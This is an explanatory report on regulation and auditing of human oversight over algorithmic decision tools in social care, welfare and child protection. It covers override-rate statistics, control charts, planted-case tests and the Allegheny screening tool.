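The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and adult social care in England. It doesn't assess or approve particular technologies, so a supplier can't offer CQC approval as proof that a tool is safe. The first principle in CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) is that AI may enhance human decision-making but not replace it. Another is that providers continuously monitor and evaluate AI outputs and processes. These principles fall under existing regulations that CQC can enforce, including Regulation 12 on safe care and Regulation 17 on good governance.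 A provider whose staff have stopped checking a tool could therefore have a problem with CQC even if no one has complained about their data.

CQC names the loss of staff skills as a risk and acknowledges that human oversight can add to workload, an effect that many policies leave out. It is less clear how inspectors will look for either. In May, CQC was still considering what AI means for its assessments, and Mills & Reeve (2026) report that it piloted its new assessment framework from June to October. If inspectors ask only whether a person reviews the outputs, every provider will probably say yes.

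### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates tools by their use, with the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing or reclaiming them. A benefits eligibility score would normally fall in this class. The Act does not name child protection screening, so an agency would need legal advice on whether such screening counts as deciding access to a service.

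The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that tidies a caseworker's notes before an eligibility decision could be exempt. If an update made it recommend who should qualify, it would probably lose the exemption.

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 sets the duties of the organisation that uses it:

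| Duty | What it means for role drift |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use. | Closing cases with a score designed for screening is likely to be a breach. |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. | A trained worker with five minutes per file may lack the support. |
| Monitor the system. If use under the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. | Someone has to be watching for the risk and have the power to suspend. |
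| Keep the system's automatic logs, where the organisation controls them, for at least six months. | An annual audit would find half the year missing if the service kept only the minimum. |
| Tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them. | The duty applies even when a member of staff has the final say. |

If an organisation changes the intended purpose of a tool so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 treats the organisation as the provider. The organisation then takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A welfare office could take on these duties by setting up a general chat assistant to recommend who should receive housing support, though few welfare offices are equipped to carry them out.

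"Intended purpose" in the Act means the use that the provider specified, for example in its instructions. The intended role is the use that the service approved, which may be narrower. Suppose a provider sells a score for screening and for reviewing open cases, but the office approves it only for screening. Staff who use it in reviews depart from its intended role but stay within its intended purpose. Substitution, where staff defer to the tool instead of using their own judgement, can also occur within the intended purpose. The relevant duty is then the one on human oversight.

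These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling already apply.

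The UK has no equivalent Act, though McLaughlin and colleagues note that UK companies may have to comply when their systems affect people in the EU. UK regulators have nonetheless taken a similar view of changes to consumer AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that new data, a new kind of action or less human oversight can alter the legal analysis even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. A council could sensibly carry out a new legal check after any of these three changes.

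### The United States and New Zealand

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

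Under the "principal basis" test, a score that began as one of several considerations could become high-impact once staff stop considering the others. An agency that classified the tool only at launch would miss this change. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, while states and counties run most child protection and much of the welfare system. It would not directly cover Allegheny County's score, for example.

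New Zealand's parliament has changed the law to allow automation openly. *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, a statement by the Public Service Association (PSA), says that the Social Security Modernisation Bill passed under urgency and made automated decisions on welfare benefits possible. The PSA is the country's largest trade union and firmly opposes the law. Its statement does not specify which decisions the government may automate or what safeguards apply, but it connects the law with plans to cut 8,700 public service jobs. Those cuts would matter for any decision that still depends on staff having time to check it.

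If a law openly authorises software to decide a benefit claim, letting it do so is not role drift. Drift could still occur if a system approved for simple renewals began to settle disputed claims. The Maxim Institute, a think tank whose report PSA cites, also warns of a slower change, in which people continue to supervise systems they no longer truly control.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

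Most of these rules assume that a person can oversee a tool if the law tells them to. Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found little basis for that assumption. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff keep their discretion, and others demanded meaningful human input. Green's first objection is that people often can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can introduce errors and biases of their own.

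His second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can make a bad tool look acceptable. Both the agency and the supplier can answer criticism of a biased score by pointing to the caseworker who has the final say. When a decision harms someone, the caseworker may take the blame for a fault she had little chance of noticing.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For a child protection score, the council would need to test whether social workers with a normal caseload notice the score's mistakes, and could no longer just say that a social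 worker makes the final decision.

One reply is that the evidence on deference is more mixed than his argument suggests. Most of Snow's interviewees, for example, did not simply defer. But this answers only part of the objection, because a worker who resists a tool can still be wrong.

Sztandar-Sztanderska found that oversight depends on the setting, which suggests another reply. If clerks fail because they lack time and fear their supervisors, the remedy may be to change the job rather than give up on human review. Green could accept most of this, but would ask the agency to show that the improved job produces better oversight. They would then disagree about what the law should presume until someone has tested this. For a tool that could separate a child from her family, Green's presumption against relying on untested oversight seems safer.

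His second stage is harder to defend for every tool. A council with 20 uses of AI could not hold a meaningful public debate on each, and a debate about transcription software would probably attract few people. Public approval also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Illinois put its Medicaid scheme into law, and New Zealand's parliament passed its welfare bill under urgency. A council could reserve public review for tools that affect liberty, family life or income.

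Human involvement also serves a purpose besides catching errors. A claimant who loses a benefit may want to explain herself to someone with the power to change the decision, and the UK's safeguards let her do so if the decision was automated. That is a good argument for having a human at appeal, but it doesn't justify telling her that a person initially judged her claim if nobody did.

Green's evidence requirement also applies before adoption, when staff are new to the tool and may be unusually careful. A test in the first month can't show that the same people will catch errors in the third year, so the agency would have to keep testing for as long as it relies on their judgement.

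## Measuring deference from routine records

Repeated testing takes staff time, but a case system that stores outputs, edits and timestamps already contains a good deal of evidence about how staff use a tool. An auditor can calculate the measures below every month without interrupting anyone's work. In the formulas, "more" means a recommendation for more intervention, such as an investigation, and "less" means a recommendation for less.

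| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Override rate | recommendations that staff did not follow ÷ all recommendations |
| Upward override rate | "less" recommendations where staff did more ÷ all "less" recommendations |
| Downward override rate | "more" recommendations where staff did less ÷ all "more" recommendations |
| Decision time | time of the final decision − time the worker first saw the output |
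| Variation between workers | actual spread of workers' override rates ÷ the spread that chance alone would produce |
| Repeated reasons | written reasons that add nothing to the output ÷ all written reasons read |

### Counting overrides

An auditor can count an override only if the log links the worker's decision to the output she saw. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, reports that working systems often don't record this link. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists override logging among its questions for checking whether a tool complies with the EU AI Act.

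The service also has to decide what counts as an override. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed way of recording work shared between people and AI, distinguishes corrections that replace the tool's decision from those that keep the decision but explain it better. Only replaced decisions should count towards the override rate, and edits to AI-written text need separate measures.

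Auditors can count overrides only where a tool recommends an action. In Allegheny County, the system defaults to an investigation for scores of 18 to 20 if the household has a child under 16, and to no investigation for scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Other reports have no default, so for those an auditor can instead plot the share that staff investigate at each score. If the line becomes steeper from one year to the next, decisions are following the score more closely.

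*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the share of reports investigated rose more steeply with the score after the county introduced the tool. Staff investigated more of the highest-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The overall share stayed at around 45%, so tracking only that figure would have missed the change.

Published override rates are hard to compare, even for one tool. Staff overrode the county's high-risk flag in 39% of cases according to its 2019 evaluation, in 34% according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, and in "about a quarter" according to research cited in the county's summary. The figures cover different periods, and the studies may also differ in whether they counted children or reports. A service should write down how it defines an override rate and use the same definition each time it measures one.

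### Splitting overrides by direction

Suppose a tool recommends investigating 160 of 400 reports and taking no action on the other 240. Staff override 24 of the 160 and 48 of the 240, which makes 72 overrides, or 18%. A year later, they override 4 of the 160 and 68 of the 240. The override rate is still 18%, but the downward rate has fallen from 15% to 2.5%, so a family that the tool recommends investigating is now almost certain to be investigated.

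For a time, a technical fault in Allegheny County's tool made some displayed scores too high or too low, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how staff responded to errors in each direction in real cases. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top band. Staff still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly flagged as high risk, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

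De-Arteaga and colleagues reasonably treat this as an argument for keeping people involved. But "wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the corrected score, and the corrected score could also be wrong about a child. The data cover the tool's first 17 months. The staff had been trained to decide without it and could see the correct records elsewhere in the system. The result is a good baseline for that office but provides little evidence of how the same staff would do in the tool's fifth year.

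### Time, workers and reasons

The median, or middle value, is the best summary of decision times. If a worker takes 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 minutes on five cases because she went to lunch during the last one, the mean is 20 minutes but the median is 2.

A short decision time isn't always a bad sign, because a worker who has read the file and saved a provisional decision may need only seconds to see that the tool agrees with her. The auditor should also measure the time from opening the file to saving that decision, and look separately at cases where the tool disagreed. In those cases, switching to the tool's answer within five seconds is much harder to defend. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the log doesn't show whether the worker was reading or on the phone.

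The auditor measures variation between workers by comparing the standard deviation of their override rates with what chance would produce. Suppose a team overrides 18% of recommendations and each worker handles 120 cases in a quarter. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.18 × 0.82 / 120), or about 3.5 percentage points, so most workers with identical habits would fall between 11% and 25%. If the actual standard deviation is 7 points, it is twice what chance would produce, and the workers probably differ in their habits or their cases.

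Such differences can be ordinary. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners in Allegheny County persistently sent reports for investigation at higher rates. A change in the ratio is more informative than its level. If the ratio falls towards 1 while the override rate also falls, the more independent workers may have started to follow the tool like everyone else.

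A simple way to test a written reason is to ask whether someone who had seen only the tool's output could have written it. "High score, investigate" repeats the output, while "school nurse saw a second bruise" adds to it. Two people should judge each reason separately, because some will be borderline. If 30 out of a random sample of 100 reasons repeat the output, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

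This measure works only if staff give reasons when they agree with the tool, because repeating its recommendation could hardly justify overriding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements.

### Two teams with the same override rate

In this invented example, two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, and each case has only two possible decisions.

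| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that the team overrides | 80 | 20 |
| Right recommendations that the team overrides | 20 | 80 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 160 |

Without any overrides, 100 decisions would have been wrong. Team A's overrides reduce that number to 40, while Team B's increase it to 160, so Team B would have done better to accept every recommendation. If Team A stopped overriding correct recommendations, its override rate would fall to 8% and its decisions would improve, so a falling override rate can be a good sign.

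The override rate combines three quantities. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, staff catch a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, and they mistakenly override a share *f* of the right ones, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For Team A this is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022, or 10%. The auditor can see only the total in the log, and many combinations of the three quantities produce the same total.

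Researchers have the same difficulty in experiments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that neither the rate of agreement nor the rate at which people change their minds shows whether they were right to rely on the AI. Experimenters can look up the correct answers, but a service needs another way to find wrong outputs, such as planted cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing actual cases alongside the numbers.

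Routine records can still help with a narrower problem, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A worker who agrees with a tool may be relying on it, or she may have reached the same view herself. If the system saves her provisional decision before showing the output, an auditor can calculate how often she gives way:

switch rate = disagreements where the worker adopts the tool's view ÷ all provisional disagreements

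Suppose staff provisionally disagree with the tool in 88 of 400 cases and switch to its view in 16 of those. That leaves 72 overrides, or 18% of all cases. Suppose overrides later fall to 48. If staff still disagree 88 times but now switch in 40, the switch rate has risen from 18% to 45%, which suggests deference. If they disagree only 56 times and switch in 8, the switch rate is 14%, and a change in the tool or the cases is a more likely explanation. This test can miss deference, because workers can learn to guess the tool's answer and enter it as their own.

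### Drawing a control chart

Override rates vary from month to month even when nobody changes how they work. A control chart helps the auditor decide which changes are too large to attribute to chance. The steps below use a baseline override rate of 18% and 400 cases a month, with the standard formula from University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*.

1. Calculate the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. Here it is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.0192, or about 1.9 percentage points.
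2. Multiply it by three, which gives about 5.8 points.
3. Draw a centre line at 18% and limits 5.8 points either side, at about 12.2% and 23.8%. These are known as three-sigma limits.
4. Plot the override rate each month, and investigate any month outside the limits.

If staff practice stays the same and the cases are independent, a month will fall outside the limits by chance only about once in 30 years. If a report about four siblings counts as four cases, the real variation is larger than the formula gives, so the auditor should count reports rather than children.

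The upper limit matters too, because a service would want to know if its staff had quietly abandoned a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

The auditor should keep the original baseline unless the tool or the definition of an override changes. If somebody recalculates the limits each year from recent months, a slow decline will move the centre line down with it and may never trigger a signal.

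Even with a fixed baseline, this chart is slow to detect gradual change. Suppose the override rate falls by one percentage point a month. It reaches 13% in the fifth month, still inside the limits, and crosses the lower limit only in the sixth, at 12%. Over those six months, staff make 84 fewer overrides than they would have at the baseline rate.

### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the baseline instead of judging each month separately. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting a gradual shift as its main use. To look for a fall, the auditor takes the baseline rate minus this month's rate, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to last month's total. If the total would go below zero, it returns to zero:

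new total = max(0, old total + baseline − this month's rate − allowance)

With an allowance of one point, about half the standard error, the same steady fall looks like this:

| Month | Override rate | Points below baseline | After allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 14% | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 13% | 5 | 4 | 10 |
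| 6 | 12% | 6 | 5 | 15 |

If the auditor sets the chart to signal at three standard errors, or 5.8, it signals in the fourth month, two months before the ordinary chart. It also gives more false alarms, roughly one every 11 years. Setting it to signal at five standard errors, or 9.6, would make false alarms very rare, and the chart would still signal in the fifth month. Real figures would vary around these values, so either chart could signal a little earlier or later.

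The advantage is greater for a small fall that lasts. If the rate dropped to 16% and stayed there, the running total would grow by about one point a month and pass 5.8 in around six months. The ordinary chart would signal only in an unusually low month, and the wait for one would average more than five years. SAS's *XCHART Statement* cites a 1976 finding that one version of the cumulative-sum chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation does so about four times as fast as an ordinary chart.

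Hospitals are a closer comparison than factories, where these charts began. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) applied such a chart to past records from an English maternity unit to track the proportion of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. The rate was 0.67% in 2005, against a baseline of 0.44%. For women having their first baby, the chart signalled at the 755th and 1,387th deliveries, months before anyone could have calculated the annual figure.

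They chose sensitive settings, though. With no real change, the chart for first births would have given a false alarm about once every 1,730 deliveries, and it covered 1,966 that year, so one of the two signals could easily have been due to chance. A council that draws many charts faces a similar problem. If it has 20, for different teams, directions and groups of families, and each gives a false alarm every 11 years, it will get nearly two false alarms a year. It would be sensible to choose a few main charts in advance and use the others to investigate a signal.

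### Innocent explanations for a fall

Sibanda and Sibanda stress that a signal shows that a rate has changed but doesn't identify the cause. They advise checking the data first. If a new form has an "ask a supervisor" button, for example, some decisions that used to be logged as overrides may now be logged as something else. The auditor can then check three explanations that have nothing to do with deference.

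| Explanation | Record to check | Deference is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has improved | Version history, and the outputs of both versions on the same past reports | Staff disagree as often in their provisional decisions but switch more |
| The cases are easier | Type and difficulty of each case, which staff recorded before seeing the output | The rate has fallen within each type of case |
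| Different people are doing the work | Start dates and override rates for each worker | The rate has fallen among people who were there throughout |

An easier mix of cases can noticeably lower the override rate. Suppose staff override 12% of recommendations in routine cases and 36% in disputed ones. In a month with 300 routine and 100 disputed cases, they override 72 recommendations, or 18%. If the next month has 350 routine and 50 disputed cases, they override 60, or 15%, even though nobody has changed how they work. The auditor can correct for this by applying each month's override rates for routine and disputed cases to the baseline mix of cases.

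If, after staff turnover, the people who stayed override the tool as often as before but newcomers rarely do, the newcomers may be deferring to it. Comparing the provisional decisions of experienced workers and newcomers on similar cases would help to separate inexperience from deference. More than one explanation can also apply at once. For example, a better tool gives staff fewer reasons to override it, but it may also make them less careful.

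### The 5% rule

Practitioners sometimes quote a fixed override rate below which human review is supposedly no longer real. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that, where some disagreement would be normal, a rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping. 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* recommends a "team coaching conversation" when the rate is below 5%. The AI Boardroom Brief, a newsletter, describes approval rates near 99%, or override rates of about 1%, as suspicious.

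No research appears to establish any of these figures. ThinkTech cites no study for its 5% threshold and acknowledges that a low rate could mean the tool is highly accurate. Its advice to compare the rate with a baseline from the first weeks of use is better than the threshold. *Adoption Telemetry* argues that nobody can propose a threshold until each organisation has specified how it will link decisions to outputs. The company Stealth Agents notes that the EU AI Act doesn't set a target rate either.

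The formula for the override rate shows why no single minimum rate works for every tool. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time and staff catch every error without making any of their own, they override 3% of recommendations and fail the 5% test. If another tool is wrong 30% of the time and staff catch only a quarter of the errors, they override at least 7.5% and pass. High override rates aren't reassuring either. ThinkTech reports that clinicians override more than 90% of the alerts from some medical software, including important ones.

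The rule is even less suitable for individual workers. Suppose a worker handles 40 cases a month and has a long-run override rate of 10%. In about 8% of months, she will fall below 5% by chance alone, with one override or none. Over a year, she has a 63% chance of at least one unwarranted coaching conversation.

A very low rate is still a good reason to look at some cases, particularly if the service has no baseline. The Polish profiling system, with its rate of under 1%, would rightly have failed the test. 4Spot Consulting is also right that an organisation should set its thresholds before launch, because people who set them after seeing the results tend to choose ones that suit them. But a council should calculate its range from its own baseline and caseload.

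### Token overrides

If managers set a target for overrides, staff may meet it by overriding recommendations they agree with. With the tool that is wrong 3% of the time, a team that already catches every error would have to overrule two correct recommendations in every 100 to reach a 5% target. The chart would show an improvement, but those two overrides could mean two unnecessary investigations, or two children who don't get a visit they need.

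The best protection is to set no target. When a month falls outside the limits, somebody should read cases, but the result should not affect anyone's appraisal. Even so, staff who have had one awkward conversation about low rates may work out what their manager wants.

An auditor can look for signs of token overrides. These are likely to bunch at the end of the month or in cases where the decision makes little difference. Staff may reverse them a few days later, and the written reasons may be vague. Reading 20 recent overrides and 20 recent agreements would probably reveal more than another month's override rate. A worker who knows about the checks could still avoid all these signs, but inventing a convincing reason would take almost as long as reading the file.

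### When logs become surveillance

Staff have good reason to object if managers use the audit logs to discipline them. Surveillance could also distort the measurements. According to research summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some of the county's call screeners already felt pressure to follow the score, and others were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Such staff may agree with the tool more often if they believe a manager sees every override.

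Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose monitoring the use of generative AI through aggregate patterns only. Their framework doesn't track individuals over time or punish anyone, and it treats an unusual pattern as a question for people to interpret. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it in casework. A council could follow it for most of the measures here, since override rates, decision times and repeated reasons can all be analysed at team level.

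Measuring variation between workers and checking for staff turnover do require individual records. As a compromise, the auditor can replace names with codes, keep the key from the workers' managers, and report only the spread within each team. Colleagues in a team of four could still guess who is who, so small teams should be combined. The service should agree these rules with staff or their union before it starts logging. Staff may also find the records useful, because a median of four minutes per file is good evidence that a team needs more people.

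A council can't promise never to identify anyone. If the log appears to show that one worker has closed 60 reports without opening a file, some of the children in those reports may be in danger, and someone has to find out. In that case, the rules should allow the auditor to give the worker's name to a designated senior manager, who should read the files and speak to the worker before drawing any conclusion.

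## Testing whether staff still judge for themselves

Logs record what staff did with a tool's output, but not what they would have done if the output had been wrong. Asking staff helps only a little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and a social worker may sincerely distrust a score but still follow it when she is busy. An auditor therefore needs to test staff in situations where a worker who judges for herself would act differently from one who defers to the tool.

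### Recording a judgement first

If a worker saves her decision before she sees the tool's output, the service has a record of her own view. The service can test the tool's influence by requiring this on a random share of cases. Suppose a team screens 500 reports in a quarter. On 100 of them, chosen at random, the worker must save a provisional decision before she sees the score. On the other 400, she sees the score straight away. Final decisions match the tool's recommendation in 85% of the first group and 96% of the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points, so seeing the score early has probably changed some decisions.

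The experiment takes about a minute per report and involves changing the software. A service that already requires a provisional decision on every case would have no comparison group, but it would also have less need for one.

The gap doesn't show whether the changed decisions were better or worse. The test also has side effects. A worker who has written down her view may defend it even when the tool has picked up something she missed. Others may enter their guess at the tool's answer instead of their own view.

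### A second worker without the tool

In a blind review, a second worker judges a report without seeing the tool's output or the first worker's decision. Competent workers often disagree, so their overall rate of agreement is weak evidence of whether the first worker defers to the tool. A more useful measure is how often the first worker sided with the tool when the second worker disagreed with it.

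Suppose a second worker reviews 100 reports and disagrees with the tool on 25, and the first worker had agreed with the tool on 22 of those. If the council did the same exercise before launch, when the scores were hidden, and the first worker's decision matched the tool's on only 12 of 25, then decisions have moved a long way towards the tool. Without that earlier result, the 22 agreements could simply mean that the tool is good.

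At 20 minutes a file, 100 reviews take about 33 hours, or most of a working week. Somebody also has to remove traces of the score from the notes. The second worker has only the file, while the first may have heard the caller's voice. A reviewer who has used the tool for three years may also have learned to rate cases as it does. The two workers will then agree, and the review will miss the tool's influence on both. Using a reviewer from a team without the tool avoids this. If any reviewer believes a child is in danger, a supervisor needs to look at the case that day.

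### Planted cases

An auditor can directly measure how often staff catch the tool's errors by planting cases with outputs the auditor knows are wrong. For example, the auditor might take a closed case in which a nurse recorded a fresh injury and attach a low risk score to it. The error should be one that the tool could plausibly make and that a careful reader could find. Two experienced workers with plenty of time can check this beforehand, because missing an error that nobody could have found doesn't show that staff deferred to the tool.

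The test also needs correct outputs, because a worker who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose the auditor mixes 30 wrong outputs with 70 correct ones. At 15 minutes per output, staff spend 25 hours on the test, and the auditor may need another 60 hours to prepare the wrong outputs.

Staff catch 21 of the 30 errors, which is a catch rate of 70%. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of catch rates that are reasonably compatible with it:

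limits = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted errors that staff caught (0.7), *n* is the number of planted errors (30), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.764 ± 0.176) ÷ 1.128, or about 52% to 83%. If the council repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true catch rate. A simpler formula in common use fails when staff do very well. If they caught all 30 errors, it would give a catch rate of exactly 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

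| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 84 of 120 | 70% | 61% to 77% |
| 210 of 300 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

Because its staff caught 21 of 30 planted errors, the council can reject the claims that they notice nearly every error and that they have stopped looking. It can't tell whether they meet a 75% minimum, or whether they have got worse since last year, when they caught 24 of 30. It would need about 290 planted errors in each test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, and few services could manage that many. But 30 are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40%, which is the kind of change a service most needs to know about.

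The interval assumes that each catch or miss is independent of the others. If one worker was responsible for seven of the nine misses, the result reflects her work more than the team's. The interval also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the auditor should read the misses as well as count them. If eight of the nine were low scores on worrying reports, the team may have stopped questioning low scores, and the council can act on that without waiting for a larger test.

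### Live, closed or fictional cases

Airports have long tested X-ray screeners during ordinary shifts. In a practice called threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Within moments, the software tells the screener that it was a test, whether or not they reported the threat. Real bombs are so rare that managers would learn almost nothing about screeners' performance by waiting for one. The screeners know that tests happen but not when, so they have a reason to look carefully at every bag.

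Passengers are not harmed when a screener misses a fake bomb. But if a social worker misses a falsely low score, a child could be seriously harmed because no one visits. A falsely high score could send an investigator to a family for no reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it ethically unfeasible to run a randomised trial of wrong scores in child protection.

A service could copy the airports more closely by having the system reveal the correct score as soon as the worker saves her decision, before anyone acts on it. That would remove most of the danger, provided the software never failed and the worker could disregard the false score. In child protection, the extra realism isn't worth the risk. The method might be acceptable in a benefit office, for a decision such as whether to ask a claimant for another document, as long as the correction came before any letter went out.

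Closed cases are realistically messy, but they contain real people's information, and a worker may recognise a family even without the names. Fictional cases avoid both problems, though their writers tend to make the error too clear-cut. With either kind, staff who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be higher than in everyday work. Putting test cases into the normal queue helps, but a worker may then try to ring a fictional school. The auditor can write down what the school would have said and give it to any worker who asks, and which workers ask is also useful evidence.

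As with the audit logs, the service should tell staff in advance who will see the results, and report them by team.

### A jump at the threshold

Many tools turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed threshold. Reports just below and just above the threshold carry nearly the same risk, so if staff judge each report for themselves, the share they investigate should rise smoothly across it. A sudden jump at the threshold suggests they are responding to the recommendation.

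Suppose a tool recommends investigation at a score of 18 or more. Between scores of 10 and 17, the share of reports that staff investigate rises by about 3 percentage points with each one-point increase in score, reaching 49% at 17. The same trend would give 52% at 18, but staff investigate 67%, a jump of 15 percentage points. With 200 reports at each score, the margin of error for the jump is about 8 percentage points.

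An analyst can run this test on existing records in an afternoon, but collecting enough reports is harder. A council that receives 200 reports a month, spread evenly over 20 scores, would take 20 months to collect 200 for each score.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a jump of this kind in judges' pretrial release decisions in a large US city. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention.

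But something else may change at the same threshold. In Kentucky, judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money for bail unless the risk was high. A jump between moderate and high after that date could come from the new recommendation or from the old labels. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, subtracted the jump that already existed before June 2011 and allowed for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. The recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

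Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a risk level. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected if a released defendant caused trouble. A council that wants staff to see a score without this pressure could leave out the recommendation.

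A jump isn't necessarily a fault. If the service's rules require a supervisor's approval to depart from a recommendation, the service intended some jump, and the auditor should watch for changes in the jump's size. The test also misses deference that is spread evenly across all scores, and it can't be used on a tool without a threshold.

### Allegheny's accidental test

The technical fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool accidentally created something close to a planted-case test on live reports. After the tool launched in August 2016, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but a few were far off.

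De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent about the same share of the highest-risk reports for investigation whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. These reports should have carried a flag requiring a supervisor's approval to screen them out. The outcomes suggest that screeners had noticed real problems. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. The investigators who decided on services do not see the scores, so they were not simply confirming them.

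However, this kind of error was unusually easy to catch because screeners could still see the correct records. If a tool had the right facts but gave them the wrong weight, screeners would see nothing wrong in those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not establish whether people who joined after the launch would have done as well.

Kawakami and colleagues later observed and interviewed the county's call screeners for a 2022 study. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screeners used the details of each allegation to work out what was probably happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score or overrule it. They did not know which data the score used, and some were curious enough to rerun the tool with slightly different data to find out. Saxena and Guha describe this as a collaborative game.

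*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with the decisions that would have resulted from following the tool alone. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because following it alone would also have meant investigating more children overall.

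In a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the credit seems to belong to the tool instead. According to the county's summary, the gap between Black and white children among the highest-risk reports shrank from 10.6 points to 1.8 after the county introduced the tool. The two results are compatible because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff with the tool to staff without it, while Stapleton and colleagues compared staff with the tool to the tool alone. Both comparisons favour staff and the tool together, though the county is not a neutral judge of its own tool.

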